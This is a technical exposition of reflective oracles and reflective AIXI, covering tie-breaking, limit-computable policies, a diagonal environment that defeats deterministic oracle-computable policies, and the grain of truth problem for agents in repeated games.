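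The oracle can answer 1 in both the first and third rows of the table, so a single answer does not show whether the actions tie. Repeating the query sometimes helps, because the oracle can vary its answer only if the probability is exactly ½, so two different answers prove a tie. However, a reflective oracle may give the same answer every time at a tie, so a long run of equal answers does not show whether there is one.

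No program using the limit-computable oracle described earlier can always tell whether two actions tie. In some environments, $B$ is slightly better at step $n$ if program $n$ halts, and the two actions tie otherwise. A program that could recognise these ties would solve the halting problem, which is impossible with that oracle.

An optimal policy needs less than this. It must choose the better action if there is one, and may choose either action otherwise. This is the consistent guessing problem again. In the earlier environment with no computable optimal policy, one action was better if program $n$ output 0, and the other was better if it output 1. The policy can make each of those choices with one query to a reflective oracle.

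The same environments show why other ways of breaking ties do not work as well:

- **Tossing a coin.** This is safe only at a known tie, whereas the oracle randomises only where both actions are optimal, so the agent does not have to know when that is.
- **Always preferring $A$ in a tie.** In the environment where $B$ is better only if program $n$ halts, this rule takes $B$ exactly when program $n$ halts, so following it would solve the halting problem. Always taking $B$ is also optimal there and trivial to compute, so the tie-breaking rule makes the task harder than it needs to be.
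- **Comparing estimates at a fixed precision.** An agent that estimates values to within $10^{-6}$ cannot distinguish 0.6000001 from 0.6, so this can give an epsilon-optimal policy but not always an optimal one.

### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the agent keeps the best action found so far and compares it with each remaining action in turn. Wyeth and colleagues credit this suggestion to the first of the two 2015 papers. The method takes $k-1$ queries for $k$ actions, each about the comparison program for the two actions being compared.

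Suppose $A$ is worth 0.5 and both $B$ and $C$ are worth 0.8. The first query eliminates $A$ and the second compares $B$ with $C$, so the agent ends with one of the two best actions. After each comparison, the action kept is at least as good as every action compared so far. This holds even if all three actions are tied and the oracle's answers form a cycle, ranking $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$.

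The order of the comparisons can affect how the agent randomises among tied actions, but all such mixtures are optimal. If all three actions tie and the oracle answers every comparison with a fair coin toss, $A$ and $B$ are each chosen with probability ¼ because they must win two comparisons, while $C$ must win only one and is chosen with probability ½.

### Which environments qualify

The theorem requires that a program can estimate the percept probabilities from above as well as from below. Otherwise, the output probabilities of $T_{AB}$ may sum to less than 1, and the oracle may assign the remainder in a way that favours the worse action.

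In the earlier choice, *safe* is worth 1, and a program can approximate the value of *check* only from below. If *check* is actually worth 0.8, the comparison program should output *check* with probability 0.4 and *safe* with probability 0.6. It can reach 0.4 for *check* because the approximations rise to the true value. But they never rule out a value of 1 for *check*, so the program can output *safe* with probability only 0.5. It runs forever with the remaining probability of 0.1. The oracle may set the cutoff for *check* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5, and if the cutoff is 0.5, the oracle may answer in favour of *check*.

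Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle whose answers concern only actions cannot complete an environment's percept probabilities. For environments, they therefore treat "estimable with the oracle" as a stronger condition than "generated by a program with the oracle". The two conditions are equivalent for a single environment that never stops, because we can relabel its outputs as actions. To find the probability of a percept $e$, we query the oracle about a program that runs the environment and outputs action $A$ if the percept is $e$ and action $B$ otherwise. This program halts with probability 1, so its cutoff equals the probability of $e$.

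Relabelling is not enough for a list of all environment programs, because some of them sometimes produce no percept. Separate relabelled queries about such a program could give percept probabilities that do not sum to 1. A typed oracle prevents this, so every program on the list defines an environment that never stops and whose probabilities can be estimated using the oracle. The theorem therefore applies to all of them.

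This class contains every environment that never stops and whose probabilities an ordinary program can estimate.

If missing probability is meant to represent death, completion can hide the danger. In the earlier perilous environment, the greedy action ended the interaction with probability ½. If the environment's program represents that ending by running forever, a typed oracle may assign the missing probability to a percept with reward 1, which makes the greedy action look harmless. To keep the danger, the program has to output percepts with reward 0 from then on.

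### A reflective version of AIXI

Reflective AIXI is an optimal policy for a mixture of all environments in this class. These environments may contain programs that use the same oracle, including other copies of reflective AIXI. To apply the theorem, we need a mixture whose percept probabilities we can estimate with the oracle.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe a method called rejection sampling for the related problem of predicting a sequence of bits. Adapted to an agent's history, it has four steps:

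1. Choose an environment at random according to the weights.
2. Find the probability that it would have produced the percepts in the history, given the agent's actions.
3. Keep the environment with that probability, and otherwise return to the first step.
4. Use the environment that was kept to generate the next percept.

For example, suppose there are only two environments, each with weight ½. Whatever the agent does, one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 at each step and the other with probability 0.9. Otherwise the reward is 0. After two rewards of 1, the method keeps the first environment with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.81. The next reward is therefore 1 with probability

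$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.9}{0.25 + 0.81} \approx 0.81,$$

which is the prediction that Bayes' rule gives.

This works for weights that a program can estimate and that sum to 1, such as $1/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$th program on the list. AIXI uses the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which a program can only approximate from below and which sum to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues note that the rejection-sampling proof does not extend to weights like these.

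*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* handles them with a mixture program that refers to its own completion. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ gives to the percepts in the history $h$, given the actions in it. The program outputs percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$ with probability

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\bar\xi(h)}\,\nu(e \mid ha),$$

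where $\bar\xi$ is the completion of $\xi$ itself. The program obtains its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem and queries the oracle to estimate $\bar\xi(h)$. The definition is not circular, because $\bar\xi(h)$ depends only on percepts that came before $e$.

Unlike the denominator for an ordinary universal mixture, $\bar\xi(h)$ is estimable with the oracle. The ratio therefore has rising approximations, and a program can output percepts with these probabilities. The oracle then completes them. Completion never lowers a probability, so multiplying both sides by $\bar\xi(h)$ gives

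$$\bar\xi(hae) \geq \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(hae) \geq w_\nu\,\nu(hae)$$

for every environment $\nu$ in the class. This makes $\bar\xi$ a dominant mixture. It also belongs to the class, so the theorem gives it an oracle-computable optimal policy. Because the weights sum to less than 1, the oracle fills in some of the probability, and the agent's beliefs may differ from an exact weighted average of the environments.

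Wyeth and Hutter (2025) emphasise in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that reflective AIXI, unlike AIXI, has the same level of incomputability as its environments. They consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of an agent that is part of the world it acts in.

### Limit-computable action probabilities

With two actions, reflective AIXI takes $A$ at history $h$ with the same probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about $T_{AB}$. The backtracking search described earlier converges to the answer probabilities of one reflective oracle, and a similar search works for typed oracles. An ordinary program can therefore run the search and estimate the action probability from the current partial oracle. These estimates converge, so the action probability is limit-computable. With more actions, each action's probability is a sum of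 products of such answer probabilities, so it is also limit-computable.

Wyeth and Hutter call this a "stochastic anytime algorithm" because we can stop the search at any time and use the current guesses to choose an action at random.

We can also turn the guesses into a deterministic policy. A program starts with $A$, switches to $B$ if the guess for $A$'s probability falls below ⅓, and switches back if it rises above ⅔. The guesses converge, so the program eventually stops switching. The final action has probability at least ⅓ under the stochastic policy, so it is optimal. The deterministic policy is therefore limit-computable, though a program with the oracle may not be able to carry it out.

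No ordinary program can estimate the action probabilities to arbitrary precision. Such a program could estimate the probability of $A$ to within ¼, then take $A$ if the estimate was at least ½ and $B$ otherwise. It would always take an optimal action, so it would be a computable deterministic optimal policy. The earlier proof that AIXI is uncomputable rules this out, because the environment used in that proof is computable and so also belongs to the reflective class.

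### Why the bounds for AIXI still hold

Leike and Hutter place exactly optimal AIXI at level $\Delta_3$, one level above limit-computable policies. Reflective AIXI is exactly optimal and limit-computable, but it solves a different problem:

| | AIXI | Reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Some may stop | None stops, because the oracle completes them |
| Mixture's percept probabilities | Limit-computable | Estimable with the oracle |
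| How the proof breaks ties | A fixed ranking of the actions | The oracle's answer |
| Upper bound for an optimal policy | $\Delta_3$ | Limit-computable |

The construction behind the $\Pi_2$ lower bound no longer works in the new environments. In that construction, *check* tied with *safe* only if program $n$ halted on every input, because otherwise *check* could end the interaction. A typed oracle replaces the ending with percepts and may give them a reward of 1. *Check* can then be worth as much as *safe* even if program $n$ fails to halt on some inputs, so the agent's choice can no longer be used to decide the $\Pi_2$ question of whether $n$ halts on every input.

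The classes also differ in that AIXI's environments assign lower semicomputable probabilities to whole sequences of percepts, while the programs behind the reflective class assign probabilities to the next percept. Leike notes that a mixture of environments defined by next-percept probabilities is no longer lower semicomputable in the sense AIXI requires. This is why reflective AIXI needs the completed mixture.

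The $\Delta_3$ proof breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the actions, which requires detecting the ties, whereas the oracle's answer may favour either tied action. Randomness is not essential at this level, since the policy built from the guesses is deterministic, but the choice at each tie must stay open until the search settles.

Wyeth and Hutter describe the result for reflective AIXI as better than any shown for AIXI, and suggest that it offers an effective approximation to AIXI. For the recursive value, it is not known whether AIXI itself is harder to compute. The search converges to the policy of an agent whose beliefs differ from AIXI's, so its actions need not approach AIXI's.

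## When is a deterministic optimal policy out of reach?

Every environment in the reflective class has a deterministic optimal policy, but a program with the oracle cannot always follow one. In one such environment, every deterministic policy that such a program can follow loses a large share of the available reward at some step, while a stochastic one is optimal. A deterministic policy is still enough if the program can recognise ties, or if the environment is computable in the ordinary sense and a small loss is acceptable.

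### Three senses of "exists"

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* remarks that deterministic optimal policies always exist but are "typically not reflective-oracle-computable". The paper gives no proof of this, and Leike repeats the remark without one. It sounds contradictory unless we separate three claims:

| Claim about a deterministic optimal policy | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| It exists as a mathematical object | Every environment in the class |
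| A program with the agent's oracle can compute it | Some environments in the class |
| A program with a stronger oracle can compute it | Every environment in the class; a halting oracle is enough if the reflective oracle is limit-computable |

A policy exists mathematically if some function from histories to actions has the required property, even if no program computes that function. For example, we can define a deterministic optimal policy from the stochastic optimal policy that makes one oracle query, by taking $A$ wherever the stochastic policy takes $A$ with positive probability and $B$ everywhere else. But this definition gives no method for finding out whether a particular probability is positive.

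A program with the oracle computes a deterministic policy if it outputs the same action on every run with probability 1, even when some of the oracle's answers are random.

If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, the third claim follows because the deterministic policy built earlier from the search's guesses is optimal and limit-computable. A program with a halting oracle can therefore compute that policy.

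### A policy that disagrees with every deterministic program

To prove that the second claim sometimes fails, we can use a policy that Wyeth and colleagues describe. We list the programs that may query the oracle as $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. At step $t$, the *diagonal policy* queries the oracle about what $T_t$ does at the current history, with threshold ½ and action $A$ counting as the output 1. The policy takes $B$ if the oracle answers 1 and $A$ if it answers 0.

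Suppose $T_n$ computes a deterministic policy. At step $n$, the oracle's answer about $T_n$ is certain, so the diagonal policy always takes the action that $T_n$ does not. Every deterministic program on the list therefore takes at least one action that the diagonal policy has no chance of taking at that step.

Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that oracle-computable policies violate *purity*, a condition in John Nachbar's impossibility theorem about players who learn to predict each other. A class of policies satisfies purity if there is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every stochastic policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions to which the stochastic policy gives probability above $\varepsilon$. The diagonal policy has no such counterpart among the oracle-computable policies.

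The diagonal policy is also on the list, say as $T_d$. At step $d$ it does the opposite of the oracle's answer about it, like the program $L$, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss. This makes the policy stochastic and avoids a contradiction.

### The diagonal environment

We can turn this policy into an environment. At each step, the environment runs the diagonal policy once and gives the agent a reward of 1 if their actions match, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it queries the oracle about program $t$ and rewards only the action that the oracle did not predict:

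| Chance that program $t$ takes $A$ at this history | Oracle's answer | Expected reward for $A$ | Expected reward for $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Below ½ | Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly ½ | 1 with some probability $q$ | $1-q$ | $q$ |

If program $t$ sometimes runs forever, the first column refers to its completed probability. The environment never runs $t$, so it always produces a percept after one query. The environment therefore belongs to the class, and some oracle-computable policy is optimal in it.

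That policy cannot be deterministic if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below ½. Suppose that $T_n$ computes a deterministic policy $\pi$, and consider any history $h$ at which step $n$ is next. The policy's next reward is certain to be 0. Even if every later reward is 1, its value is at most

$$V^{\pi}(h) \leq (1-\gamma)\left(0 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots\right) = \gamma.$$

Taking the other action at step $n$ gives a reward of 1. Even if every later reward is 0, the optimal value is at least $1-\gamma$. The policy therefore falls short by at least

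$$V^{*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h) \geq (1-\gamma) - \gamma = 1 - 2\gamma.$$

For example, suppose program 7 is the policy $\pi$ that always takes $A$. At step 7 the oracle predicts $A$, and the environment rewards only $B$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the policy's value at step 7 is at most 0.1, while the optimal value is at least 0.9. A more complicated deterministic program does no better at the step that matches its number.

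The loss occurs at every history of the right length, including those that the policy's own actions produce. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss is also large enough that no deterministic oracle-computable policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal at every history, even for $\varepsilon = 0.79$.

The bound $1-2\gamma$ is positive only when $\gamma < 1/2$, but a small change to the environment extends the result to more patient agents. Each program now governs a block of $m$ consecutive steps instead of a single step. A deterministic policy then gets a reward of 0 at every step of its own block, where it could have had 1. At the start of the block, its value is at most $\gamma^m$ and the optimal value is at least $1-\gamma^m$, so the shortfall is at least $1-2\gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and blocks of 44 steps, the shortfall is more than 0.98.

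This proves the 2016 remark for at least one environment with any reflective oracle, but it does not justify the word "typically". For instance, if $A$ always gives a reward of 1 and $B$ always gives 0, the deterministic optimal policy is trivial to compute. Wyeth and colleagues write more cautiously that deterministic optimal strategies may fall outside the class.

### Why the stochastic optimal policy survives

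The optimal policy that makes one oracle query, $P$, is also a program on the list, say program $m$. At step $m$, the environment rewards whichever action the oracle did not predict for $P$, so it is not obvious how $P$ can still be optimal.

Suppose first that step $m$ is the last one whose reward counts. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle predicts $A$ for $P$. The expected reward is then $1-q$ for $A$ and $q$ for $B$.

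- If $q$ is above ½, $B$ is better, so $P$ always takes $B$. The oracle should then never predict $A$, so $q$ should be 0.
- If $q$ is below ½, $A$ is better, so $P$ always takes $A$. The oracle should then always predict $A$, so $q$ should be 1.
- If $q$ is ½, both actions have an expected reward of ½, so $P$ may take either.

Only $q = ½$ is consistent. The oracle may answer at random about $P$ only when $P$ takes $A$ with probability exactly ½, so $P$ must toss a fair coin. This random choice is optimal because the oracle's random prediction creates a tie between $P$'s actions.

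The oracle could not avoid this by always giving the same answer to $P$'s query comparing the two actions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for a single choice between two actions, the answer to such a query satisfies the reflective condition if and only if the agent that acts on it maximises its expected utility. If $P$ always took $A$, the environment would reward only $B$, so $P$ would not maximise its expected utility and the oracle's answer would violate the reflective condition.

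$P$ earns ½ on average at this step, and no other policy can earn more at the same history. A deterministic policy such as "always take $A$" also earns ½ here, but it fails at a different step, the one that corresponds to its own program.

The tie also survives a change in the rewards, whereas in the two-step example with the coloured light, changing one reward by any amount broke it. Suppose that at step $m$ the environment pays only 0.9 instead of 1 when $B$ is the rewarded action. The expected rewards are now $1-q$ for $A$ and $0.9q$ for $B$. By the same reasoning they must be equal, so $q = 1/1.9 \approx 0.53$ and both actions are worth about 0.47. $P$ still has to take each action with probability ½, and the oracle's answer about $P$ shifts to restore the tie.

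A small enough difference in later rewards has the same effect. Tossing a coin earns ½ on average at every step of the original environment, so the optimal future value always lies between ½ and 1, and the choice at step $m$ can change it by at most ½. If $\gamma$ is below ⅔, this change is too small to outweigh a guaranteed reward of 1 now, so $P$ must still randomise at its own step.

### Attempts to remove the randomness

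Running $P$ 1,001 times and taking the more frequent action does not always give a deterministic policy. It works wherever $P$ always takes the same action, but if $P$ takes each action with probability exactly ½, the majority is also a fair coin toss.

Another attempt uses the oracle to round $P$'s probabilities. A new program queries the oracle about $P$ with threshold 0.3 and takes $A$ if the answer is 1 and $B$ if it is 0. An answer of 1 means that $P$ takes $A$ with probability at least 0.3, and an answer of 0 means that $P$ takes $B$ with probability at least 0.7. The new program therefore takes only actions that $P$ might take, so it is also optimal. It is random only where $P$ takes $A$ with probability exactly 0.3.

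However, the rounding program is also on the list, and it must be random at its own step if $\gamma$ is below ⅔. $P$ therefore has to take $A$ with probability exactly 0.3 at that step. The same argument works for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so no threshold removes the randomness everywhere.

A program can, however, produce a deterministic optimal policy by writing down its random choices. It goes through all histories, runs $P$ once at each, and records the action in an infinite table. There are only countably many histories, so with probability 1 every recorded action is one that $P$ takes with positive probability, and the table is a deterministic optimal policy. This does not contradict the result for the diagonal environment, because the program writes a different table on each run. The environment can query the oracle about the program, but the answer doesn't reveal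 the coin tosses of a particular run.

An agent that followed such a table would behave just like one that ran $P$ as it went along, because a complete history never repeats and the agent would consult each entry at most once. The difference matters only to someone who wants to predict the agent, since they could read its actions from the table but would get only probabilities from the code of $P$.

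### When a deterministic policy is enough

If there are no ties, the oracle's answer to $P$'s query is always certain, so $P$ is already deterministic. Even with ties, if one action is always among the best, the policy that always takes it is deterministic and optimal. In the earlier choice between *safe* and *check*, for example, always taking *safe* is optimal even though no program can tell in general whether the two actions tie.

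A program can also handle ties if it is given a positive number $\delta$ such that two action values are either equal or at least $\delta$ apart. In the example with the coloured light, the rewards are multiples of 0.1 and the weights and probabilities are all ½ or 1, so the values of the first moves are multiples of 0.025, and $\delta = 0.025$ works. If a program estimates both values to within 0.005, the estimates differ by at most 0.01 when the values are equal and by at least 0.015 when they are not. The program can therefore detect the tie at 0.40 and go *left* every time.

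With a reflective oracle, the estimates may vary from run to run because some of the oracle's answers are random. The program's conclusion stays the same because the margin is larger than the possible error. In the diagonal environment, no program can compute such a margin for every history, since it could then compute a deterministic optimal policy.

A deterministic policy is also enough for epsilon-optimality in an ordinary environment that never stops and whose probabilities a program can estimate without an oracle. In such an environment, the estimates are the same on every run, so Leike and Hutter's method of taking the action with the highest estimate always selects the same action.

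If the program needs a reflective oracle for its estimates, the same method still gives an epsilon-optimal policy, but the policy may be stochastic. When two actions have nearly equal value, small random differences between the estimates can determine which one the program takes, so it does not make the same choice every time. Either choice loses very little value.

An ordinary program cannot simulate the diagonal environment because it would have to run program $t$, which may never halt. Suppose the environment instead runs program $t$ only for a fixed number of steps and rewards $A$ if the program has not finished. An agent can then repeat the environment's calculation and take the rewarded action every time. This works even at the step where the environment runs the agent's own program. The agent has to complete the environment's time-limited run before it can act, so its program exceeds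 the limit, the environment rewards $A$, and the agent takes $A$.

Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable builds a separate ordinary environment to punish each computable policy. The diagonal environment defeats all deterministic oracle-computable policies at once, which is possible because a reflective oracle gives an answer about every program, including those that never halt.

### What a stronger deterministic policy costs

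If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, a program with a halting oracle can compute a deterministic optimal policy $D$ for the diagonal environment. Every deterministic program on the environment's list suffers a loss, but the list contains only programs that use the reflective oracle. The environment therefore assigns no step to $D$, and $D$ avoids the loss.

For the same reason, other programs can no longer predict $D$. A query to the reflective oracle must name a program on the list, and no program on the list computes $D$. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a limit-computable reflective oracle, all oracle-computable policies are limit-computable. The converse is false, because $D$ is limit-computable but not oracle-computable.

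An environment that contains $D$ can therefore fall outside the class as well. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action $D$ would take at the same history, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy is then $D$, so no oracle-computable policy is optimal, whether or not it randomises.

Allowing a small loss does not make the policy oracle-computable. The optimal value in this environment is always 1. If a stochastic policy takes $D$'s action with probability $s$ at some history, it loses at least $(1-\gamma)(1-s)$ there. A policy that always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with $\varepsilon$ below $(1-\gamma)/2$, must therefore take $D$'s action with probability above ½ at every history. If that policy were oracle-computable, a program could query the reflective oracle about it with threshold ½ and determine $D$'s action with certainty.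 The program would then compute $D$, which is impossible. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this rules out every $\varepsilon$ below 0.05.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI faces a *realizable* learning problem, meaning that the true environment is among those it considers possible. Realizability is no longer guaranteed if the environment contains an agent that follows $D$.

We could bring $D$ back into the class by extending the list to programs that may also call a halting oracle, but the new list would have its own diagonal environment. The existence proof for reflective oracles still works, because a call to the halting oracle is another step with a fixed result, and the new reflective oracle can answer queries about $D$. In the new diagonal environment, $D$ and every other deterministic policy on the list fail at their own steps, so a deterministic optimal policy again needs more computing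 power than the programs on the list have.

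## What happens when the environment contains other optimal agents?

An agent in a game can treat the other players as part of its environment. If all the players act optimally with the same reflective oracle and know each other's policies, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which every policy is optimal given the others. Players who do not know each other's policies can still approach an equilibrium in a known repeated game if their beliefs give some probability to how the others actually behave. The oracle-computable policies are a large class that meets this condition. For a long time, only very small classes were known to meet it, and two impossibility results suggested that no large class could. The result for oracle-computable policies requires that optimal players sometimes randomise and that payoffs be computable with the oracle.

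### The environment that one player sees

In a game with $n$ players, all players act simultaneously at each step. The game $\sigma$ maps the complete record of play and the $n$ current actions to a probability distribution over $n$ percepts, one for each player. Player $i$ sees only its own actions and percepts, which make up its history.

Once the other players' policies are fixed, the game and those policies determine how likely each percept is for player $i$. They therefore form an ordinary environment $\sigma_i$, which Wyeth and colleagues call player $i$'s *subjective environment*. If two players see each other's actions, player 1's subjective environment is player 2's policy plus the rule for the rewards.

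If some information is hidden, the subjective environment includes the inferences that player $i$ should draw. Suppose an opponent in a card game gets a high or a low card with equal probability, always bets on a high card, and bets on a low card half the time. After a bet, the subjective environment gives probability $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$ to the card being high when the opponent reveals it.

In general, the probability of a percept $e$ is a ratio:

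$$\sigma_i(e \mid ha) = \frac{\text{probability of } hae}{\text{probability of } ha}.$$

Player $i$'s action probabilities appear as the same factor in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The subjective environment therefore depends on the game and the other players' policies but not on player $i$'s policy, which lets player $i$ compare its own policies in a fixed environment.

If the other policies are oracle-computable and a program can estimate the game's percept probabilities, a program with the oracle can estimate $\sigma_i$. It finds each action probability by binary search, without running the other players' programs, and combines these probabilities with the game's. The earlier theorem then applies, so player $i$ has an oracle-computable optimal policy.

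### Equilibrium in a single round

Fallenstein and colleagues first worked out the connection with Nash equilibrium for single-round games with two actions per player. Each player $i$ chooses an action by making a single oracle query about a comparison program $E_i$, as before. Here $E_i$ computes the expected payoffs of the two actions by running the other players' programs, which is safe because each makes only one query and then halts.

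The players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to these $n$ queries satisfy the reflective condition. This follows from the earlier result that, for a single choice, the answer is reflective exactly when the agent maximises its expected utility. In a game, all $n$ answers are reflective exactly when every player does this at once, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

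In Matching Pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. For player 1, heads is worth $q$ and tails is worth $1-q$, so $E_1$ outputs heads with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(q - (1-q) + 1\right) = q.$$

For player 2, heads is worth $1-p$ and tails is worth $p$, so $E_2$ outputs heads with probability $1-p$. We can now check which values of $p$ are consistent:

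| Player 1's chance of heads, $p$ | Player 2 must play | Player 1 must then play | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Tails | Tails | No |
| Below ½ | Heads | Heads | No |
| ½ | Either | Depends on $q$ | Only if $q = ½$ |

Every reflective oracle therefore makes both players toss fair coins. The tosses are independent because each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness.

Now suppose that player 1 wins only ½ for matching on tails. Heads is still worth $q$ to player 1, but tails is worth $(1-q)/2$, so the two are equal when $q = 1/3$. In the new equilibrium, player 1 still plays heads half the time, but player 2 plays heads a third of the time, so a player's payoffs determine how its opponent randomises.

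Other games have several equilibria. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side. Each driver's comparison program outputs *left* with the same probability that the other driver goes left. Depending on the oracle, both drivers go left, both go right, or each tosses a fair coin, in which case they choose different sides half the time.

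Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if such a game has rational payoffs, each of its Nash equilibria arises from some reflective oracle. To construct the oracle, we fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and find an oracle that is reflective for all other queries. The fixed answers are reflective too, because they form an equilibrium. Players who share an oracle therefore end up in the same equilibrium without needing to agree on one.

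### Best responses in long games

In a game with many rounds, each player's subjective environment depends on the other players' policies, so each player's optimal policy depends on everyone else's. Despite this circularity, Wyeth and colleagues prove that for any game whose percept probabilities an ordinary program can estimate, there are oracle-computable policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ that are each optimal given all the others.

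The proof combines two procedures described above. The first takes programs for the game and for all the policies and returns a program that estimates player $i$'s subjective environment. The second takes that program and returns a program for an optimal policy. Together they form a procedure $B_i$ that takes all the players' programs and returns a best response for player $i$.

We need programs $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ such that each $P_i$ behaves like the best response that $B_i$ returns when given $P_1, \ldots, P_n$. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write one program that takes a player's number $i$ and a history $h$ and does the following:

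1. It obtains its own code.
2. It fixes the player number in that code at 1, 2 and so on up to $n$, which gives the code of $P_1, \ldots, P_n$.
3. It applies $B_i$ to these programs.
4. It runs the resulting program on $h$ and takes the action that it outputs.

The first three steps only manipulate code, and the last makes only a few oracle queries, so the program always halts.

The policies remain optimal even after histories that they would never produce. Game theorists call such an equilibrium *subgame perfect*. But with hidden information, some histories are impossible under the other players' policies whatever player $i$ does. The ratio that defines the subjective environment is then 0/0, so optimality after those histories depends on what value we assign to it.

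*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* already stated this theorem and pointed out that the equilibrium policies are limit-computable if the reflective oracle is. But such an equilibrium presupposes that all the players have each other's code. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player to choose an equilibrium policy when the others' policies are private. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock would naturally choose paper instead of randomising equally.

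### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always acts optimally given them. Kalai and Lehrer show that if the beliefs are compatible with the policies the players follow, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately.

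A simple way to meet this condition is to give the other players' true policies a positive prior probability, however small. This is the *grain of truth*. It is enough because a belief with a grain of truth can only make a limited amount of error. Suppose that there are two actions and that a belief gives every history at least a fraction $c$ of the probability that the true policy gives it. A standard result of information theory then bounds the expected sum of all squared prediction errors:

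$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\text{predicted chance of heads} - \text{true chance of heads})^2\right] \leq \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1c .$$

With $c = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the bound is 6.9. Each prediction that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect fewer than 700 such predictions over the infinite game.

The difficulty arises because players' beliefs affect their behaviour. A player with beliefs about a class of policies follows a best response to those beliefs, which may lie outside the class. The other players' beliefs may then lack a grain of truth, meaning that they assign zero probability to the policy this player follows. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

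A class with only one equilibrium policy for each player meets the condition, but then there is nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no belief can give positive probability to every policy in it.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a small solution. Each player cooperates or defects at every step, with rewards such as these:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
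|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The class consists of *grim-trigger* policies $g_0, g_1, g_2, \ldots$ and $g_\infty$. The policy $g_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy $g_\infty$ never defects first.

Suppose a player is sure that its opponent follows some grim-trigger policy. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Until then, the player only has to decide when to stop cooperating, so its best response is another grim-trigger policy.

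With $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating forever against $g_\infty$ has value 0.6, while defecting immediately has value $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. Against an opponent who will stop at a known step, the best response is to stop one step earlier. Two such players therefore either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever, depending on their prior beliefs.

The 2016 paper notes that adding *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, breaks this solution. Suppose a player has just defected for the first time and thinks its opponent is playing either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The opponent will now defect in either case. But if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the player can restore cooperation by accepting one bad round and continuing to cooperate. With the rewards above, trying this for two rounds is better than defecting forever if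 the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 10 per cent.

No policy in the enlarged class does this. Grim-trigger policies never return to cooperation, and tit-for-tat would punish the opponent for punishing it. The best response is therefore outside the class, and adding it may create the need for another policy.

Matching Pennies shows that a natural infinite class can fail too. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) describe two players who each believe the other is repeatedly tossing a coin of unknown bias. Suppose both players initially consider all biases equally likely, and both play heads in the first round. Each then assigns probability 2/3 to the other playing heads next. If they care only about the next reward, player 1 is certain to play heads and player 2 is certain to play tails. Neither is tossing a coin with a fixed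 bias, so each player's beliefs rule out what the other is doing.

### A belief about all oracle-computable policies

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all oracle-computable policies. This class contains every policy whose action probabilities an ordinary program can estimate, including all the grim-trigger policies, tit-for-tat and every policy that flips a coin with a computable bias. We have seen that it also contains an optimal policy for any environment that a program can estimate with the oracle. Solving the grain of truth problem therefore only requires a belief about the whole class that a program can estimate with the oracle.

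A belief about an opponent's policy can be written as a single stochastic policy. For example, if a player thinks its opponent is equally likely to always play heads or always play tails, it can treat the opponent as following one policy that tosses a fair coin at the start and sticks with the result. We need a dominant mixture $\zeta$ of the oracle-computable policies that is itself oracle-computable. "Dominant" here is unrelated to a "dominant strategy" in game theory, which is a best action whatever the opponents do.

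If a program can estimate the weights $w_\pi$ of the policies and they sum to 1, the ordinary weighted average is a dominant mixture in the class. With weights based on program length, we need the same method as for reflective AIXI's mixture of environments. Wyeth and colleagues define a program $Q$ that outputs action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

$$\sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\frac{\pi(h)}{\zeta(h)}\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

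where $\pi(h)$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$, given the percepts, and $\zeta$ is the oracle's completion of $Q$ itself.

As before, the program estimates the denominator by querying the oracle about its own code. The denominator is never zero, because the class includes a policy that chooses each action with equal probability, and $\zeta$ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this policy gives it.

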